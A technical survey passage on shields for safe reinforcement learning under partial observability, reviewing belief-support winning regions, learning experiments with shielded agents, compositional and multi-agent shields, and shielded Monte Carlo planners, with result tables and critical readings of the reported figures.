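| Rocks 4 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁵ |
| Rocks 6 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
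| Refuel 7, 7 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.7 × 10⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁸ |
| Evade 6, 2 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| Evade 7, 2 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Avoid 6, 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Avoid 7, 4 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Intercept 7, 1 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 6.2 × 10³ | 9.2 × 10⁴ |
| Intercept 7, 2 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10³ | 2.9 × 10⁴ |
| Obstacle 6 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁷ |
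| Obstacle 8 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The region only doubled in Evade 6, 2, but in Rocks 6 it grew by a factor of about four trillion, over 284 rounds and 13,650 calls to the solver. Such factors exaggerate the change, because a set of m states that look alike has 2ᵐ − 1 nonempty subsets, so a few large sets dominate the count. The two region sizes for Rocks 6 are close to 2⁴⁴ and 2⁸⁶, as they would be if the largest stored set grew from 44 to 86 states. Still, in simulations, the larger regions left an agent that moved at random visibly more freedom to move.

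Junges and colleagues report that their final regions coincided with the maximal ones. They could check this only on the three instances where the decision-diagram method finished. On those instances the agreement is conclusive, because the true maximal region lies between the incremental result and the upper bound from the decision diagrams.

For five of the other nine instances, the final region contains about 90% or more of all supports, so the search missed at most about a tenth of them. It may still have missed supports in smaller groups of look-alike states, which hardly affect the total. For the other four, Obstacle 8, both Intercept instances and Refuel 7, 7, the region is a small fraction of all supports, and the experiments do not show how much of the maximal region it covers.

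### Later methods

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, a later paper from 2023, runs the incremental search to the end and stores only the winning region. Whenever the planner considers an action, the method computes the supports that could follow and looks them up in the region, so it doesn't need to write out a table of allowed actions.

Explicit enumeration is still possible when the agent can reach only a few supports. In 2026, Scarbro and Mangal built a support-based shield by enumerating the supports breadth-first. This worked for a version of Obstacle and for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, but Refuel had too many reachable supports. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* limits the number of supports by splitting the shield into parts.

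Van der Vegt and colleagues developed a faster method for problems in which the agent sees its state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. For example, a robot may know its own position but not where an obstacle stands. Once the agent has ruled out an environment, it never has to consider that environment again. This makes the decision problem PSPACE-complete instead of EXPTIME-complete.

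Their program explores part of the space of supports and solves that part twice. It first treats all unexplored supports as losing, which gives a region that is certainly winning. Then it treats them as winning, and any support that still loses is certainly losing. The program repeats this on new parts until it has determined whether the initial support is winning or losing. Like the incremental search, it stores only the largest winning sets.

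With a limit of 30 minutes and 32 GB, the program was faster than an explicit analysis of beliefs on almost all test problems. Van der Vegt and colleagues also compared it with the incremental search and found that the kind of policy the incremental search looks for does not suit some of these problems. The incremental search also cannot prove that no winning policy exists. Their own program can miss winning policies when the model contains cycles, because it simplifies the problem to a game in which an opponent may choose a different environment at each step.

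In *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) reduce the number of supports in a general POMDP before analysing them. Their method handles tasks more complex than reach-avoid specifications, such as visiting a place infinitely often while avoiding traps. It first finds the groups of states in which an agent with full observability could satisfy the task forever, and discards every support that contains none of these states. Among the remaining supports, it looks for groups that the agent never has to leave and where the agent almost surely satisfies the task. To check a group, it tracks the true state together with the support, which avoids the mistake in the lift example.

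The computation took 105 seconds for a rock-sampling task with 3,136 states and about 190 seconds for a grid task with 43,200 states, where the state counts are for the POMDP combined with the task. Zhou and colleagues did not compare these times with those of the incremental search, and the two methods compute different things. Their region contains supports in which the agent can continue its task forever, but it may omit supports from which the agent must first travel there. Their planner tries to maximise the probability of reaching this region. A reach-avoid shield would also need the supports along the way.

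## Does a shield speed up learning?

A shield often speeds up learning when rewards are rare, mainly because fewer episodes end in a crash before the agent has received any reward. But in some tasks it makes little difference, and in others it slows learning or lowers the final reward.

The most detailed evidence under partial observability comes from experiments that Carr and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2023. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (2022), Carr, Jansen and colleagues wrote that shielded agents need "an order of magnitude fewer training episodes". In the published abstract, they claim only that a shield can improve learning speed and final performance, which fits the mixed results better.

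### Six tasks and five learning methods

Carr and colleagues used one instance of each of the six grid problems from the previous section, with shields from the incremental search. The agents received these rewards:

| Task | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Rocks | +10 for collecting a valuable rock, +10 for delivering it, −10 for collecting a dangerous one |
| Refuel | +10 for reaching the opposite corner |
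| Evade | +10 for reaching the escape door |
| Avoid | +1,000 for reaching the goal, −1,000 for being caught, −1 per step |
| Intercept | +1,000 for meeting the other robot, −1,000 if it escapes, −1 per move |
| Obstacle | +1,000 for reaching the exit, −1,000 for entering a trap, −1 per move |

These rewards are sparse. In Refuel, for example, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so it cannot tell from rewards whether it is getting closer. Episodes had a limit of 100 steps in most tasks and 350 in Evade.

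Two of the five learning methods, deep Q-learning (DQN) and double DQN, estimate the future reward of each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Soft actor-critic (SAC) combines the two approaches and here used a neural network with memory.

The researchers applied the shield through action masking. They trained agents with and without a shield, and in each case the agent's input was either the latest observation or the current belief support. They trained REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes and the other methods for 100,000 steps. At regular intervals, they averaged the reward over ten evaluation episodes.

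The experiments mostly used the software library's default settings, which were not tuned for every task and method. Better settings might have narrowed the gap between shielded and unshielded agents.

### Violations during and after training

The next table gives the number of safety violations by REINFORCE agents, averaged over the six tasks. The agents in the last two rows trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes before the researchers removed it.

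| Agent | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues label these figures as violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one violation, so they must be totals. Without a shield, the agent therefore violated the specification in 63% of its 5,000 training episodes. The zeros for the shielded agent are expected from the proofs, which apply when the partial model matches the simulator, as it did here.

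The second column is harder to interpret because the paper does not state how many episodes that column covers. The number must be at least 1,023. If it is another 5,000, the trained agent without a shield still violated the specification in about 20% of episodes.

The two columns together probably cover more than 5,000 episodes, although the caption could also mean that 5,000 is their total. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* reprints the counts for the agents with and without a shield and adds that the unshielded agent succeeded in 25% of runs during training and 40% afterwards. If these rates describe the same runs, at most 75% of training episodes had a violation, so 3,153 violations require at least 4,204 episodes. At most 60% of later episodes had one, so the 1,023 later violations require at least 1,705 more episodes, for a total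 of over 5,900.

### Why rewards come sooner

After an episode ends, REINFORCE makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. If nearly every episode ends in a crash, the agent has few examples of success to learn from.

In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average, and about 95% of its episodes end with a large negative reward. With a shield, it cannot crash, and it reaches the goal after about 47 steps on average. This is well within the 100-step limit, so a shielded agent should often collect the reward of 1,000 even before training.

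A shield can also close off dead ends. Carr and colleagues describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads to one of three regions:

- Region A has no dangers but also no way to the goal.
- In region B, every path eventually reaches the goal.
- Region C has a small probability of leading to a bad state.

An agent that starts by acting at random explores region B in only a third of its episodes. The agent may take a long time to learn that C is dangerous, especially if C offers a shorter way to a reward. A reach-avoid shield blocks both A and C, so every episode goes through B. An avoid-only shield would block only C, so the agent could still get stuck in A.

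Penalties can also discourage an agent from exploring. In Avoid, an unshielded agent learned to stay in its starting corner, where the patrols could not reach it. This earned −100 per episode, while the best policy earns 991. If we ignore step penalties, leaving the corner is better on average only if the agent reaches the goal in more than 45% of its attempts, and an untrained agent is unlikely to manage that. A shielded agent that leaves the corner can't be caught, so at worst it runs out of time and earns the same −100.

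### Is the belief support enough?

Perhaps the agent would do just as well if it received the belief support as an input and had no shield.

The support is a useful input. Suppose an agent sees an orange or a blue signal at the start and much later must choose between two actions based on the colour. If its only input is the latest observation, it has no record of the colour by then, but the current support can preserve it.

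In Avoid and Obstacle, agents learned faster from the support than from the latest observation, even when they had a shield. In Obstacle, a shielded REINFORCE agent needed about 2,000 episodes to learn the task from observations alone, but learned quickly when it received the support.

But a shield helped more than the support did, and agents with the support but no shield still made unsafe choices. The support describes where the agent might be now but not what its next action might lead to, so an agent without a shield has to learn that by trying.

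Another experiment in Obstacle separates the effect of blocking actions from the effect of giving the agent more information. Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the observation, the belief support and a list of the actions that the shield would have allowed, which it was free to ignore. It did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. Since the unshielded agent had more information, much of the shield's benefit in this task came from blocking actions.

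A DQN agent's value estimates in the same task illustrate why an agent may take an unsafe action even when it knows the support. At one point, the agent could have been in either of two columns of the grid. It valued moving south at 784 and moving west, the next best option, at 733. Moving south was good from one column but risked a collision from the other. The agent moved south twice and hit a trap. When the support contained only cells in the riskier column, its estimate for moving south was −456.

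Carr and colleagues attribute the mistake to the algorithm's difficulty with high uncertainty. But even perfect estimates can favour a risky action, because the agent maximises its average reward. In Obstacle, hitting a trap instead of reaching the exit lowers the reward by 2,000 points, and each step lowers it by one. Taking a 1% risk of hitting a trap therefore raises the average reward if it saves more than 20 steps.

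### Could better rewards replace the shield?

A common remedy for sparse rewards is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for progress. Carr and colleagues tested it by rewarding agents during training for getting closer to their target, then evaluating them with the original rewards.

With the extra rewards, the agents learned faster in the first 1,000 episodes, but their final performance was sometimes worse than with sparse rewards. Without a shield, the extra rewards seemed to encourage risky exploration. This could happen in Refuel, for example, because a reward for getting closer to the target discourages a detour to a charging station.

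When the researchers let the agents observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Much of the tasks' difficulty therefore came from hidden information.

The shielded agent consistently earned more than the unshielded one with the original rewards, with shaped rewards and with full observability. These comparisons average the rewards over all six tasks, rescaled so that 1 is the best achievable result. But the scales are not equivalent, since an agent that waits in the corner in Avoid scores 0.45, while one that never reaches the target in Refuel scores 0. The averages therefore show that shields helped overall, but not how much they helped in a typical task.

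### Tasks where the shield helped little or did harm

In Evade, the shield only slightly improved REINFORCE's results. It often blocked nothing, and when it did block an action, the agent usually had an equally good alternative. At one point the shield prevented a move south, and the agent went east instead. At another it blocked both south and east, and the agent scanned the grid, which reduced the number of places where the pursuer might be. Many of the blocked actions had only a tiny chance of causing a collision, so an unshielded agent could take them and rarely collide.

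The shield raised the success rate of a randomly acting agent in Evade from about 1% to 8%. This shortens the average wait for a first reward from 100 episodes to about 12, but most episodes still end without one because a shield keeps the goal reachable but does not steer the agent towards it.

In Refuel, a shield can lower performance. An unshielded agent can head for the far corner even if its battery might run out, and with luck it arrives in under 13 steps. The shield makes the agent turn back and recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of power, so the journey can take several attempts. When Carr and colleagues made the episodes very short, the unshielded agent often reached the goal and the shielded one never did. The shielded agent learned a near-optimal policy only when episodes were long enough.

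This does not contradict the proof that a fair agent almost surely reaches the goal, because the proof does not limit the number of steps. Carr and colleagues note that one can also compute shields for specifications with a deadline. Such a shield could not help if every way of meeting the deadline involved some risk.

All the learning methods that Carr and colleagues compared in Intercept benefited from the shield, but DQN and double DQN still struggled to find the best policy. The researchers suggest that these two methods had too little data to interpret the belief supports.

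Another reason may be that the DQN and double DQN networks were too simple for the task. Their published settings list a single hidden layer and no activation function. If the listing is accurate, the networks could represent only weighted sums of their inputs, because a neural network needs an activation function to represent anything more.

### Removing the shield after training

A designer might want to remove a shield that is stricter than necessary, for example because some bad states are unfortunate but not dangerous. Removing the shield also makes the agent easier to analyse, since the designer no longer has to verify the agent and shield together.

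A shielded agent never experiences the actions that the shield blocks, so it does not learn to avoid them. When Carr and colleagues suddenly removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, the agent committed 1,867 violations in the remaining 4,000, a rate of about 47%. It still did better than an agent trained without a shield, because it had already learned how to reach the reward.

The gradual method applies the shield with a probability p that falls from 1 to 0. This lets the agent take a few unsafe actions and learn from them while most of its episodes still go well. The agent committed only 27 violations during training, and its reward stayed close to that of an agent that kept its shield.

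The paper gives the learning rate as the amount by which p falls, but not how often it falls. If the decline was slow, the shield was still preventing violations for much of training. The count of five violations after training is therefore better evidence that the agent had learned to act safely on its own. The published abstract describes such agents as remaining safe, but some violations still occurred, and without the shield the agents have no guarantee of safety.

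Studies of other safety mechanisms also warn that agents can come to depend on them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) examined monitors that step in when a system is about to become unsafe, and concluded that training with one always carries this risk. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that the dependence does no harm if the mechanism stays in place after training.

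### Other tests under partial observability

Few later papers have tested learning with shields under partial observability. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, agents succeeded in 90% of runs during training with an ordinary shield and 75% with a shield assembled from smaller parts. Both groups reached 95% after training. The assembled shield slightly slowed learning in small problems.

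The paper is not an independent replication of the 2023 study, because the two share a lead author and much of their software. It also repeats the counts of 3,153 and 1,023 violations, although it lists only four tasks.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) provides clearer evidence of harm. It studies several agents, each with its own limited view of the environment. One shield was so cautious that the agents could barely move, and trained agents did only slightly better under it than agents acting at random. Another shield gave the best results, whether the agents trained with it or the researchers added it after training.

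Scarbro and Mangal tested safety and usability, not learning speed. They found that a shield based on belief supports can be too conservative to use when a neural network interprets the agent's sensor data, because even rare misreadings keep the support large. If a shield blocks almost every action, the agent has almost nothing left to learn.

### Tests in which the agent sees the state

Results with full observability are similarly mixed. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package while sharing the airspace with a second drone, which the shield treated as hostile. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, though both eventually earned similar rewards. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same advantage in a grid where an opponent tries to catch the agent. The shield handles avoiding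 capture, so the agent can concentrate on its task.

In a second test by Könighofer and colleagues, the drone had to fly past buildings in a wind that blew it off course 5% of the time. They compared a zero-risk shield with two shields that allowed an action if the lowest achievable risk of a crash in the next 20 steps was at most 3% or 5%. Agents with the 3% or 5% shield learned faster and earned more reward than agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, while the other two let it pass between buildings at a slightly greater distance from the walls.

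The same method's effect on learning speed can also vary by task. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), shielded agents sometimes needed fewer episodes than unshielded ones to reach similar performance, as in water-tank and taxi tasks, but they sometimes needed more in grid and pavement-navigation tasks.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) tested a shield without strict guarantees on two video games:

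| Game | Best score without shield | Best score with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 34,753 | 57,504 | 11,726 | 8,579 |
| Seaquest | 11,400 | 7,040 | 15,697 | 4,889 |

Violations fell in both games, but the best score rose in one and fell in the other. The researchers did not repeat the runs with different random seeds, so chance may explain part of the differences in score.

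### Why a shield can slow learning

Könighofer and colleagues give two main reasons why a shield might hinder learning. Experience of unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and a restrictive shield may keep the agent from discovering the best policy.

A post-shield can also cause the learning algorithm to credit a reward to the wrong action, because the shield replaces the agent's choice. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield chose. But *Safety Filtering While Training* states that on-policy algorithms, which learn from the choices of their current policy, must record the action that the agent chose. The right action to record therefore depends on the algorithm. Action masking avoids the problem because the agent always carries out the action it chose.

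A shield need not lower the reward that an agent can eventually reach while staying safe. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an MDP combined with a fixed shield is another MDP, so algorithms that are guaranteed to converge still do. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train without taking the safety mechanism into account and still do as well in the long run as one that trained with the safety constraints in mind. Neither result bounds how long learning takes.

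An agent's performance can depend on when it first gets the shield. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents trained with a shield with agents given one only after training. The agents trained with a shield did better, because the others had often learned strategies that the shield then kept interrupting. When penalties for violations were low, agents with no shield had the lowest costs, but they did so by breaking the safety rules.

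## How are shields used in larger problems and inside planners?

Because the number of belief supports grows exponentially, analyzing the whole model can be infeasible even for small grids. Designers can split the model into parts and compute a shield for each. They can also let a planner choose actions by examining only situations near the current one. The planner still needs a shield to guarantee safety, so researchers often combine the two.

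### Splitting the model into parts

In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu divide the 8 × 8 Obstacle grid into four quadrants. The model of each quadrant also includes the cells just outside it that the agent could enter in one move, and an agent that enters one of these exit cells stays there forever. The incremental SAT-based search computes a sub-shield for each quadrant. At run time, a program tracks the possible states in every quadrant, and the agent may take only the actions that all the sub-shields allow.

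Each part has up to 37 states, so the four parts together have at most 5.5 × 10¹¹ supports, compared with about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ for the whole grid.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that the combined shield never allows an action that could lead to a bad state. The proof requires that the parts cover every state and that the tracking includes every state the agent could be in when it crosses a border. Any state the agent might enter next then belongs to a part whose sub-shield has checked it.

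But the theorem does not guarantee that the combined shield allows any action. Suppose an exit cell is a slope from which every move slides into a pit. In the smaller model, the agent stays on the slope, so the sub-shield lets it step there, and the next sub-shield then has to block every action. The agent can also get stuck if it doesn't know which of two parts it is in and the two sub-shields allow different actions.

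For reach-avoid specifications, the method treats exits towards the goal as local goals. The paper does not prove that reaching these local goals one after another leads to the real goal, but agents with sub-shields usually succeeded in the experiments.

The table gives computation times in seconds, with a limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The numbers after each name mean the same as before.

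| Instance | States in the whole model | Time for one shield | States in a part | Time for all sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 8 | 65 | 18 | 37 | 5 |
| Obstacle 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle 20 | 401 | Over time | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel 10, 12 | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuel 16, 18 | 4,609 | Over time | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade 8, 2 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Evade 10, 2 | 16,391 | Over time | 7,121 | 1,609 |
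| Intercept 10, 1 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Intercept 16, 1 | 49,235 | Over time | 10,032 | 4,601 |

The paper claims that the method can handle problems two orders of magnitude larger than before. In these instances, the largest solvable model grew by a factor of 1.6 in Obstacle and Evade, 3.8 in Refuel and 5.1 in Intercept. The sub-shields also handled a 16 × 16 version of Evade, but the size of its full model is unknown because it was too large to build within the time limit.

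The researchers chose the parts by hand. For Evade and Intercept, they used 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and the other robot's. They suggest that a program could find suitable parts by searching for weakly connected regions of the model, but they did not test this.

Splitting the model can also help agents learn in fewer episodes. In problems too large for a single shield, agents that practised from starting points in every part of the model needed about 2,000 episodes, compared with about 3,500 for agents that always began at the usual start.

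### Planning by simulation

A planner does not need to prepare an action for every possible belief. It can wait until the agent is in a particular situation and then search ahead from there. Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which David Silver and Joel Veness introduced in 2010, does this with a simulator of the environment. It represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, called particles, and builds a tree of possible histories. It repeats these steps thousands of times before each real action:

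1. Draw a particle at random and treat it as the true state.
2. Move down the tree. At each history h, simulate the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c·√(log N(h) / N(ha)). Here V(ha) is the average return so far after taking a, N counts visits, and c is a constant that controls how much the planner explores.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and continue with a simple rule, such as random actions, up to a fixed depth.
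4. Use the resulting return to update the averages along the path.

The square root is large for rarely tried actions, so the planner occasionally returns to them. After the simulations, the agent takes the action with the best average, receives a real observation and starts a new search from the matching history.

POMCP can handle very large models because it only samples from them. But it maximises average return, and a limited number of simulations can miss a rare disaster.

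### Where in the search to check actions

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng add a shield to POMCP. In their example, a robot is on a slippery 6 × 6 grid, where each move takes it one cell with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. After its first move, the robot may be in the second or third cell of the top row, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. If it is in the third, moving east could take it into the obstacle, so the shield blocks that move.

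They tested two ways to apply the shield:

- **Prior pruning** removes the unsafe actions from the current decision before the search begins. Later steps of each simulation ignore the shield.
- **On-the-fly backtracking** checks every simulated step and cuts off any branch that leaves the winning region.

Each method used either one winning region for the whole model or factored regions computed for smaller parts. The table shows the average return over ten runs. A dash means computing the region took more than one hour.

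| Instance | States | Unsafe visits per run, no shield | Return, no shield | One region, pruning | One region, backtracking | Factored, pruning | Factored, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle 6 | 37 | 1.0 | 979 | 930 | 968 | 922 | 969 |
| Obstacle 8 | 65 | 2.0 | 972 | 977 | 980 | 963 | 980 |
| Obstacle 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
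| Refuel 9, 6 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel 12, 8 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| Rocks 6, 3 | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocks 8, 4 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | – | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocks 9, 6 | 1,200,000 | 1.9 | 1,008 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

No shielded run visited an unsafe state. Backtracking earned more reward than pruning in every instance, often by a wide margin. With pruning, the planner can choose an action because it leads to a good route, but the shield then blocks that route when the robot gets there. Backtracking leaves such routes out of the estimates. Even so, in the largest Rocks problem, backtracking earned only about half as much reward as the planner without a shield.

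Sheng, Parker and Feng call the extra running time from shielding negligible. The shielded planners took between one sixth and two and a half times as long per step as the ordinary planner, and never averaged more than 1.41 seconds per step. They were sometimes faster because they had fewer branches to explore.

### Joining factored regions

The algorithm computes the factored regions by starting with the part that contains the goal and finding its winning region. It then moves to the neighbouring parts, where exits into that region count as goals, and continues outwards. This is stricter than the method of Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, which accepts an exit as a goal if the next part leads towards the real goal. Sheng, Parker and Feng prove that the combined regions are productive, but their proof assumes that the robot's whole support crosses a border at once. It doesn't cover the case where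 the robot may be on either side.

Factoring can also lose winning supports. In one example, a robot stands just inside a room, one cell west of the start of a safe route. If it moves east, it might slip two cells and hit an obstacle. It can instead step back into the previous room and move east again, repeating this until it slips two cells and lands at the start of the safe route. The analysis of the whole grid finds this plan, but the factored algorithm misses it because each room's guarantee depends on the other's and the algorithm has to establish one of them first.

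### Supports made of samples

The safety proofs for these planners assume that the particles include every state the agent might be in. The experiments used 10,000 particles. If a state has a probability of one in 100,000, 10,000 independent samples will miss it about nine times out of ten, and the shield may allow an action that is unsafe from that state. The method also samples the outcomes of each action, so it could miss a rare outcome. The runs without unsafe visits are good evidence about these test problems, but the safety guarantee depends on the sampling.

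A planner can avoid this problem by computing the support exactly from the history. Zhou and colleagues' version of POMCP does this at each point of a simulation, using the simulated actions and observations. Tracking exact supports takes more computation than tracking samples.

### Keeping enough charge in a battery

Including the battery level in a model's states, as Refuel does, would make the model about 1,000 times as large for a battery with 1,000 units of charge. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) keeps the battery level separate from the states. If an action is safe with 30 units of charge, it is also safe with 31, so the shield needs only one number for each support and action: the lowest battery level at which the agent may take that action.

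The shield allows an action exactly when the agent can still be certain of reaching a goal without running out of charge. The proof assumes that the agent can read its battery level and recognise a charging station, and that it cannot keep acting forever without using charge. If the battery sensor has a known maximum error, the agent can subtract that error from the reading.

Charging stations complicate the computation because an agent may be able to recharge forever at a station from which it can't be sure of reaching the goal. The algorithm looks for supports where this could happen and removes the charger from them in the model, so that a plan relying on such a charger counts as running out of power. Removing one charger can expose another dead end, so the algorithm repeats the search until it finds no more.

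Ajdarów and colleagues built the shield into POMCP and applied it to simulated steps as well as real ones. Their planner, FiPOMDP, stores the exact support at every point in the search tree. They tested it on a version of the tiger problem in which listening uses charge, an underwater vehicle with a noisy position sensor, and an electric car in Manhattan. In each cell, the first number is with the shield and the second is without it.

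| Problem | Runs without running out of charge | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 85% accurate listening | 100% / 99.9% | 99.5% / 99.4% |
| Tiger, 60% accurate listening | 100% / 86.8% | 57.3% / 48.5% |
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 100% / 61% | 98% / 60% |
| Underwater vehicle, 12 × 12 grid | 100% / 8% | 92% / 7% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 100% / 6% | 87% / 5% |
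| Electric car in Manhattan | 100% / 99% | 50% / 56% |

The shield helped the underwater vehicle most because the ordinary planner nearly always ran out of charge on the larger grids. In Manhattan, the ordinary planner reached the goal slightly more often. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that this planner took a quick route with a small risk of running out, while the shield forced a slower one. But with only 100 runs each, a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

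Computing the shield for Manhattan took 65 seconds, although the model has 22,434 states. Little is hidden from the car except whether traffic is light, medium or heavy. With three possible states for each observation, there are at most seven supports per observation, or about 52,000 in all. The shield for the 20 × 20 underwater grid took about eight minutes to compute. Using this shield raised planning time from 29 to 34 seconds per decision.

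### Rules learned from a planner's behaviour

Computing a winning region requires a model of every possible transition. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) instead builds a shield from an expert's rules and records of the planner's past decisions. The expert writes a rule with unspecified values, such as "open the right-hand door if the probability that the treasure is there is at least x", and can require x to be above 0.9. A solver then chooses x so that the rule agrees with as many of the recorded decisions as possible.

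The shield checks only the first action of each search. It allows an action if the current belief satisfies the rule or is close enough to one of 1,000 sample beliefs that do. If no action passes, the agent takes a default action that the expert considers safe, such as listening.

Mazzi and colleagues tested the method by setting POMCP's exploration constant too low, which made the planner settle on actions too early. In the tiger problem, the average return was 3.70 with the correct constant, with or without the shield. With the worst setting, the return fell to −4.17 without the shield but was 3.70 with it, after the shield changed 647 decisions over 1,000 runs. This shield was built from the faulty planner's own records, so the expert's minimum of 0.9 and the solver's tolerance of bad examples were enough to recover good rules.

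In the second test, a robot had to travel quickly along a cluttered path. With the correct constant of 103, the shield changed only 7 of 3,500 decisions and raised the return from 24.7 to 26.0. With a constant of 70, it raised the return from 4.9 to 9.0, still far below the return of a correctly configured planner. The rule covered only the highest speed, so it could not correct bad decisions at lower speeds.

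These shields have no proof of safety like the one for winning regions. The solver fits the rules to past behaviour, and the tolerance allows some beliefs that violate them. Even a perfectly enforced rule may allow some risk, as it does whenever the agent in the tiger problem opens a door.

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, add rules that limit risk directly, for example by blocking a fast move if the chance of a collision is above 5%. They present this as an advantage in problems where some risk is unavoidable. But the limit applies to each action separately, and twenty actions that each carry an independent 5% risk give a 64% chance of at least one collision.

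### When safety depends on several agents

With several agents, whether an action is safe can depend on what the others do at the same moment. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. A central shield can allow the other three combinations. If the agents must choose separately, each needs its own list of allowed actions, and every combination from the two lists has to be safe. The lists can't both contain 1, so at least one agent has to give up an action that is sometimes safe.

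*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the environment into areas with separate shields. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it stays where it is. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents get stuck at these borders even when crossing would be safe, because the shields do not share information. In its method, shields can merge when agents come close together and split when the agents move apart.

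Agents can also rely on promises. If the second agent in the example promises always to choose 0, the first is free to choose 1. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) puts the agents in a fixed order, so that each relies only on promises from earlier agents. Adalat and colleagues check all the promises together, which allows two agents to rely on each other's promises. A learning algorithm then chooses among the sets of promises that passed the check. But their agents observe the full state, so the method does not solve the problem of separate observations.

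### Agents with separate observations

In a decentralised POMDP, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations, without knowing what the others have observed. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) presents an early method for agents that cannot communicate. The method splits a central shield into local ones, but assumes that all the agents observe the same safety-relevant information.

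Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) drop this assumption in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*. They note that without it, finding local shields is undecidable in general, although a zero-risk shield for a single agent is computable. The undecidability must come from memory, since only finitely many shields use just the latest observation. Their algorithm always stops, but it sometimes reports failure even when a suitable set of shields exists.

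In their example, two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only the first agent can tell the states apart. The first can adapt if the second always takes the same action, but the reverse fails because the second doesn't know which state it is in. The algorithm therefore has to choose the allowed combinations of actions for different states together. It uses a SAT solver to find choices that leave every agent with at least one action for every observation.

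In one set of tests, two agents moved around a grid and could see only adjacent cells unless one of them switched on a flashlight, which then took several steps to recharge. The table gives average returns and, for agents without a shield, violations per 100 episodes in parentheses.

| Grid and recharge time | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
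|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6, 3 steps | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6, 6 steps | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10, 2 steps | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10, 3 steps | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |
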